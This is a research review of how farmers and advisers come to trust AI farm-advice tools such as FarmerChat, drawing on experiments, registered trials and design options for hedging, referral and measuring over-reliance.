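Extension workers increasingly have their own AI tools, which may correct the workers as well as be corrected by them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how people react when AI corrects a human adviser. They recruited 157 adults online to play students planning their courses with an adviser. The participants could not check the adviser's guidance themselves, much like a farmer who asks which chemical is safe.

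About half of the participants had no problems. The others chose a course that wasn't allowed, and the adviser didn't notice at first. Some advisers then found the problem by checking a rule book. Others asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or had an assistant that checked it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

People rated how likely they were to use the adviser again on a scale from 1 to 7:

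| How the adviser's work was checked | No error | Error, then corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Errors by the adviser clearly reduced people's willingness to return and their trust in the adviser. Without AI, that trust averaged 85 out of 100 when the adviser made no error and 64 when the adviser made one. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise when it caught the mistake.

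The penalty looked smaller when an AI caught the error, especially if it did so automatically, but this pattern could be due to chance. Each group had only 22 to 29 people, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a modest effect. The experiment therefore leaves open whether AI correction protects advisers.

These results give advisers a reason to keep quiet about their mistakes, because an extension worker who admits an error may lose the farmer. If admitting an error loses an adviser 2 points of goodwill and being caught hiding one loses 5, hiding it preserves more goodwill on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. If automatic checks really did reduce the loss from an admitted error to 0.6 points, that threshold would fall to 12%. The 5-point loss is a guess, because nobody in the experiment hid an error. Kim and colleagues mention hiding errors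 as an intuitive response but add that it isn't always ethical or practical.

It also matters when the adviser finds the mistake. The farmer loses nothing important if an extension worker privately checks an answer with a chatbot and corrects it before the visit. But if the worker discovers after the visit that the recommended dose was too high and says nothing, the farmer is left to use it, and may repeat the mistake next season or blame the seed. Other advisers also miss the chance to learn from the error.

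The experiment differs from farming in several ways. People met the adviser once, in a simulation that took about 17 minutes with the questionnaire, and they lost nothing through the error. A farmer may have known an extension worker for years and have nobody else to ask, so one mistake may do less damage to the relationship. The AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether farmers will blame the worker or the chatbot when a worker passes on a chatbot's wrong answer. But since participants seemed to hold the human responsible even when the AI visibly took part, extension workers have reason to fear being blamed. They might then check the chatbot's advice more carefully, or stop using the chatbot in front of farmers.

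### How FarmerChat reaches farmers through extension workers

Farmers can use FarmerChat directly or through an extension worker. Some workers ask the chatbot a farmer's question and pass on the answer. The farmer may not know that an AI was involved, so any success or failure of the advice will affect trust in the worker. Other workers help farmers install the app and ask their own questions. In that case, the worker has vouched for the tool, and the farmer then learns about it from its answers.

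High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, conclude from a case study that FarmerChat improves access to advice but still tends towards one-way communication with individuals. They argue that it needs to be part of social structures that farmers already trust and to give farmers ways to respond. Rural 21 reports that some users doubt AI advice at first, but that good experiences and coordination with advisory services build their trust over time. Both accounts treat rising trust as progress, but more trust helps farmers only if the advice is reliable.

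Two large randomised trials are under way. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered one in Kenya, where field staff help farmers install the app and show them how to phrase questions. Some villages also see a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise aspirations and encourage people to try new things. Extension workers have no special role in the Kenyan trial, but they are the main channel in the Ethiopian one, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026).

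| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 600 villages in Nakuru County | 317 villages in Oromia |
| Planned sample | 3,000 observations | About 2,600 farmers and 317 extension workers |
| Groups | 150 villages each: app, video, both, neither | 106 villages where extension workers get training, 106 where they are also encouraged to sign up farmers, 105 with neither |
| Main outcomes | Use of extension, knowledge, adoption of good practices, control over decisions | Use of FarmerChat, knowledge, confidence in decisions, adoption of better practices, productivity |
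| Trial dates | September 2025 to March 2027 | May 2026 to January 2028 |

The registry lists both trials as ongoing and gives no results for either.

### What the trials can detect

Unlike usage statistics, both trials include a control group, which shows what similar farmers do without the tool. If farmers with FarmerChat harvest and earn more than the control group, relying on it benefited them on average. Even then, many farmers could have followed bad advice and many others could have ignored good advice.

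Most of the main outcomes measure use or attitudes. A farmer who adopts a recommended practice counts as a success, even if the practice was wrong for that farm. Greater confidence in decisions may mean that farmers have learned to judge advice, or that they have stopped questioning it.

The Ethiopian trial may also miss moderate effects. It can reliably detect a difference in annual farm revenue of about 21%, so gains or losses of 5% from the chatbot's advice would probably go unnoticed. The registry entry lists the smallest detectable increase in fertiliser use as 3.5 percentage points, from a starting level of 45%. But it also lists this increase as 0.17 standard deviations, which would be about 8.5 points for individual farmers. The 3.5-point figure may be based on the variation between village averages, which is smaller than the variation between farmers. If it isn't, the trial is less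 sensitive to changes in fertiliser use than that figure suggests.

Comparing the two groups of Ethiopian villages with trained extension workers will show what happens when the workers also bring farmers onto the app. It won't show what the workers add, because no Ethiopian group gets the app without them. The Kenyan farmers use the app without extension workers, but they differ from the Ethiopians in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

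To measure appropriate reliance, researchers would need to know which answers were right. In the user tests that Rural 21 describes, reviewers check FarmerChat's answers for technical accuracy and for whether farmers could afford to follow them. Researchers could do the same for a random sample of answers in the trials and ask the farmers who received them what they did. They could then count how often farmers followed good advice and rejected bad advice. In Ethiopia, they could also compare villages where extension workers sign farmers up with villages where they don't. If farmers in the first group followed more of both the good and the bad advice, the workers would have increased reliance without making it more appropriate.

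## Introducing an AI adviser in its first season

A provider can choose where to launch an AI adviser, which questions it answers at first, how it words its answers and what farmers see before they depend on it. These choices are difficult because early errors can do both harm and good. A farmer whose first answers are all correct is likely to keep using the tool but may stop checking it, while one who sees mistakes early may check more carefully or abandon it. In the cooking-video experiment, students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but also underestimated what it did well. They had to finish the task, whereas a farmer with the same low opinion could stop using the tool.

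### Launching only where the tool is accurate

Better accuracy helps with both problems. If a tool is right 80% of the time, about 33% of farmers will find that its first five answers are all right. If it is right 95% of the time, about 77% will. More farmers may then stop checking the answers, but there are also fewer errors for them to miss.

The best-documented example is the AI monsoon forecast that about 38 million Indian farmers received in 2025. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared six AI models with the historical average date of the monsoon's arrival in each area, which farmers often know already. They ran models on past years back to 1965 and counted false alarms separately, because a farmer who sows too early can lose the crop. In India's main monsoon zone, most models had errors about two days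 smaller than those of the historical average for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Beyond 15 days, most models were no better than the average.

The models were also overconfident, so the programme combined two of them with historical rainfall records to correct the stated probabilities. It left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and areas where arrival dates vary a lot over short distances, so farmers there got no forecast.

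A chatbot is harder to test because it answers so many kinds of question. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) argues that the usual method of comparing answers with Wikipedia or web searches is inadequate for farm advice, and compares them with expert-checked facts instead. A provider could run such tests for each crop and topic and let the chatbot answer questions only on the topics that pass. If it answered about 300 test questions on maize fertiliser without an error, the provider could rule out an error rate above 1%, but would have to repeat the test after every update.

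### Starting with low-stakes questions

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends introducing an AI product in stages and explaining what it can do, what it can't do and how it may change. A farm chatbot could begin with advice on sowing dates and weeding, and add advice on pesticides later. A wrong answer in the first month would then do the farmer little harm, and they would be able to use the chatbot again.

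The drawback of starting with easy questions is that the trust farmers develop carries over to questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, as it did in the experiment with familiar and unfamiliar pictures. If a provider adds pesticide advice after three months of good answers, farmers may trust it because the earlier advice was reliable.

It may help to start with questions whose answers are quick to check and do little harm if wrong, such as tomorrow's rain or the name of a familiar weed. The farmer would then see the tool's failures as well as its successes. The provider could also introduce pesticide advice as a separate service with its own accuracy figure. Neither idea seems to have been tested on farms.

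### Telling people what to expect

People may be less disappointed by an imperfect tool if they know its limits beforehand. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested this with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. People expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50%. In their first experiment, showing people an accuracy figure lowered their expectations by about 11 points, though they still expected more than 50%.

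In the second experiment, people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed requests. Beforehand, some people saw the accuracy figure, some saw examples of how the assistant worked, and some got a slider that controlled how readily it highlighted a sentence. Among people using the version that missed requests, those who had been prepared in one of these ways rated their acceptance at 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.56 for those who had not. The preparations made no clear difference with the version that made false alarms, which people liked more once they had used it. The researchers suspect that ignoring a wrong highlight is easier than finding a request the assistant has missed.

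The preparations took people only about 15 seconds on average, but they did not improve how accurately people handled the emails, so the results don't show that honest expectations help users spot errors. There is modest evidence that honest expectations can keep users, since the benefit appeared in only one version, where just 23 people had no preparation. The slider had the clearest effect, in line with the earlier finding that control makes people more tolerant of errors.

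Precision Development's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* drew a similar lesson from the Karnataka games and proposed emphasising that forecasts are probabilities. Repeated calls later explained this to the coffee growers but barely softened their reaction to errors. A short statement at first use may work better, but nobody has compared the two with farmers.

### How an answer expresses doubt

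A provider can also state uncertainty in each answer. Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
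| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages come in steps of four, so each phrase was probably judged only about 25 times. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could therefore be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large for that. A provider that works in 16 languages would need to test its phrases in each, because a literal translation may sound more or less certain than the original.

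Doubtful wording helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they sounded certain. Experiments on hedging have had different results. In one, described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact wording. In another, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

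Both results are possible with the tool that is right 80 times in 100 and the farmer who is right 60 times. If the tool hedges on every answer and the farmer therefore ignores a random 30, the farmer makes 74 right decisions (56 by following the tool and 18 alone), compared with 80 by following every answer. If the tool instead hedges on only 30 answers, 15 of them wrong, and the farmer decides those 30 alone, the farmer gets 18 of them right. The tool is right on 65 of the other 70, for a total of 83.

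But questions that are hard for the tool may also be hard for the farmer. If the farmer is right on only 40% of the hedged questions, the total falls to 77. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a study by Zhang and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. People sensibly accepted more of the AI's high-confidence answers, but their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low. A hedged answer is therefore more useful if it also names someone the farmer can ask.

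### Refusing or referring dangerous questions

For some questions, giving no answer may be better than giving a doubtful one. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) classifies pesticide doses, disease diagnosis, food safety, eligibility for government programmes, extreme weather and spending on inputs as high-risk. A chatbot that refused all questions on these topics would have few left to answer. The paper instead proposes that the software look for evidence, judge whether there is enough, and only then answer, refuse or pass the question to a person.

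In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) built a Bengali chatbot along these lines. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming the crop, the chatbot asks which crop it is. If the photo shows rice but the question is about potatoes, it asks the farmer to choose between them. It refers questions about certain dangerous chemicals to a telephone helpline. Before it sends an answer, a separate check removes any dose that official guidance doesn't support.

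In tests, the chatbot stopped all 30 treatment questions that named no crop and let through all 170 that did. The dose check removed 114 of 118 errors the researchers had inserted and rejected none of the 38 original answers. If a system like this had covered sesame, it might have removed the fomesafen dose Wu received, because guidance on sesame would not have supported that dose. But the final check covers only doses, and Reza and colleagues did not measure what farmers did with the answers.

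*Pezego-HITL* (2026) proposes a stricter system for Ghana, in which local extension officers verify the AI's pest advice before farmers see it. The system stores approved answers for reuse, which saves the officers' time but could repeat an officer's mistake on many farms. Farmers with caterpillars in their maize may also be unable to wait for a busy officer to approve the advice.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals to advise also make people less willing to accept later advice. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions, after explaining that it would advise only when its input was useful. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance,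 53% of those who had experienced the refusals accepted that advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower after refusals (68% compared with 73%), but the difference could be due to chance.

The refusals may not fully explain the difference among the confident people. When the AI gave one group no advice, it told the other group to choose a different but equally good option, which may have annoyed people who knew their own choice was sound. All the AI's advice was good and nobody learned the results, so the experiment can't show whether refusals help people reject bad advice. It does suggest that experienced growers will tolerate a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer. Novices may find such a chatbot less useful, so a refusal should come with the phone number of someone who can help.

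### Prompting a check and reporting errors

Another approach is cognitive forcing, in which the software makes the farmer think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for the farmer's own decision first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, while displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. However, people tend to dislike it, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) adds that it takes time and may lead them to reject useful help. A provider should therefore save it for decisions where a mistake would be expensive. The earlier checking calculation justifies a prompt before spraying an unfamiliar herbicide, but not before weeding.

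The prompt should send the farmer to a source outside the chatbot, such as the product label or a dealer. Links to sources are a weaker check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the AI's answer.

After giving advice, the provider can report errors that farmers would not notice on their own. If one herbicide answer in 1,000 is wrong and a farmer asks ten such questions a year, the farmer will get a wrong answer about once a century. A provider that answers 100,000 of these questions a year will have about 100 errors to learn from. It could warn everyone who received a wrong answer and publish how often its advice on each topic was right. The provider has to pay experts to find the errors, and some users will leave when they hear about them.

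### Practising with errors before the season

The most promising way around the conflict is to let farmers see the tool fail in training, where no crop is at risk. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this approach with 24 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft's air supply with an automated aid. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half of them also trained with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults.

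Later, when the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail in training. By the next missed fault, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first failure. A farmer who learns the same way could lose a harvest. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the first gap is statistically significant.

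The training did not carry over to a different kind of error. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, students who were given wrong diagnoses in training became more careful about diagnoses but not about missed faults. So a farmer who practises with wrong rain forecasts may still follow wrong herbicide advice. Even training on the right errors may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

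A provider could also describe the tool's weak points instead of demonstrating them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people the known failure patterns of a language model. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting which questions it would get wrong. But their predictions became less accurate on some topics, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. On moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and participants saw the same questions before and after training.

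An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that similar teaching did not improve people's answers when they worked with a language model. Stringham and colleagues point out that people may know the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. A farmer who learns that a chatbot is often wrong about goat diseases benefits only if there is a vet or extension worker to ask.

Errors during practice can still drive people away. In the Karnataka games, false alarms about imaginary weather lowered what farmers offered to pay for the real service. Training should therefore show the tool's successes and errors in realistic proportion, and show how the farmer could have caught each error. If the tool is right 80% of the time, a session with 20 decisions should contain about four errors. A provider might reasonably include more errors about chemicals than farmers would normally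 meet, if it tells them so.

### The Nigerian trial of risk communication

A trial in northern Nigeria may show whether farmers decide better when a chatbot explains risk. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, registered it in June 2026, with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages. All of them can use a chatbot through the messaging app Telegram. The researchers assigned 60 villages, with 420 households, to each of four groups:

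| Group | What farmers get |
|---|---|
| T0 | Fertiliser advice, rainfall forecasts and expected returns, each as a single figure |
| T1 | The same, plus how much harvests and prices could vary and what that means for profit |
| T2 | The T1 chatbot and a short video about risk and how to ask about it |
| T3 | The T1 chatbot and a game in which farmers invest in fertiliser, see the payoff and learn to ask about the odds |

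Comparing T1 with T0 will show the effect of stating the risk, and comparing T3 with T2 will show whether practice works better than a video. The main outcomes are fertiliser investment and management, yields, profits, and farmers' trust, satisfaction and sense of control. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no published results.

A poor household that learns how much it could lose may be right to buy less fertiliser, so buying more would not necessarily mean better decisions. Profits are a better guide but vary widely. If yields have a correlation of 0.1 between households in the same village and a standard deviation of half the average, the trial could reliably detect a yield difference of about 12% between two groups.

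The researchers could also use the trial to study errors, although that is not its purpose. In some villages, the rain will probably fail and farmers will lose money on fertiliser. If farmers in T1 knew this could happen, they may blame the chatbot less than farmers in T0, who saw only a single expected return. The researchers could compare how many in each group still ask the chatbot for advice the next season.

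### Measuring reliance on real farms

To find out whether any of these designs makes reliance more appropriate, a provider would need four records for each decision it studies:

1. **The plan.** Before showing the advice, the chatbot asks what the farmer would do without it.
2. **The advice.** The provider saves the exact answer, with the version of the software.
3. **The action.** Someone asks or observes what the farmer did, and why. A farmer who wanted to follow the advice but couldn't afford it goes in a separate category.
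4. **The judgement.** An agronomist later decides whether the plan and the advice were right, using what was knowable at the time and without seeing which was which.

The plan is essential because a farmer who sprays after the chatbot recommends spraying may have intended to spray anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe measures that use only cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Over-reliance is then the share of cases in which the farmer gave up a right plan for wrong advice. Under-reliance is the share in which the farmer kept a wrong plan despite right advice. The figures in this table are invented:

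| Question | Right plan, wrong advice | Followed the advice | Over-reliance | Wrong plan, right advice | Kept the plan | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing date | 40 | 8 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Herbicide | 20 | 14 | 70% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Both together | 60 | 22 | 37% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The upper rows show that these farmers trust the tool too little on sowing dates and far too much on herbicides, while the bottom row suggests a moderate problem in both directions. A general warning could reduce over-reliance on herbicide advice, but it could also make farmers ignore more of the good advice on sowing.

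These measures leave out farmers who have no plan, or whose plan and advice are both wrong. These farmers may be the most exposed to bad advice, so the provider should also report how often they followed it without asking anyone else.

Asking for a plan is a form of cognitive forcing and may change what the farmer does. To check, the provider could ask for a plan on a random sample of questions and see whether farmers follow the advice less often when asked than when not asked. The sample would have to be large, because estimating over-reliance to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 cases in which the farmer's plan was right and the advice was wrong. If such cases make up 5% of decisions, the provider needs about 1,900 decisions for each type of question.

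### An ethical trial of early errors

Researchers can study how farmers respond to errors that happen anyway, since they can't deliberately give bad advice about real crops. Forecasts suit this best, because a wrong forecast soon becomes obvious and the researchers don't have to hide anything. They would enrol farmers before the first forecast and follow all of them, including those who stop using the forecasts. After ten forecasts, they would compare farmers who received their only wrong forecast at the start with those who received it near the end, then compare them again the next season. They would need many forecast areas, because all the farmers in an area receive the same wrong forecast.

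For chemicals and diseases, the errors should occur only in simulated decisions. Before the season, researchers could randomly assign new users to four groups:

- a written warning and no practice;
- practice on an imaginary farm with no errors;
- the same practice with four errors near the start;
- the same practice with four errors near the end.

Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone which advice had been wrong and how accurate the real tool was. All four groups would then use the same tool for their own crops. The researchers would record who was still using it at the next planting and how often farmers checked recommendations for unfamiliar chemicals. They would also invite everyone, including those who had left, to a second simulated session with some wrong herbicide advice. The simulation would let them measure over-reliance without endangering a field, though people may be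 less careful with an imaginary crop than with their own.

If half of the farmers normally keep using the tool, detecting a rise to 60% would take about 385 farmers per group, or more if the researchers assigned whole villages to each group. The real tool should always give the best advice available. If reviewers find a dangerous answer during the trial, they should warn every affected farmer immediately, even if this spoils the comparison.
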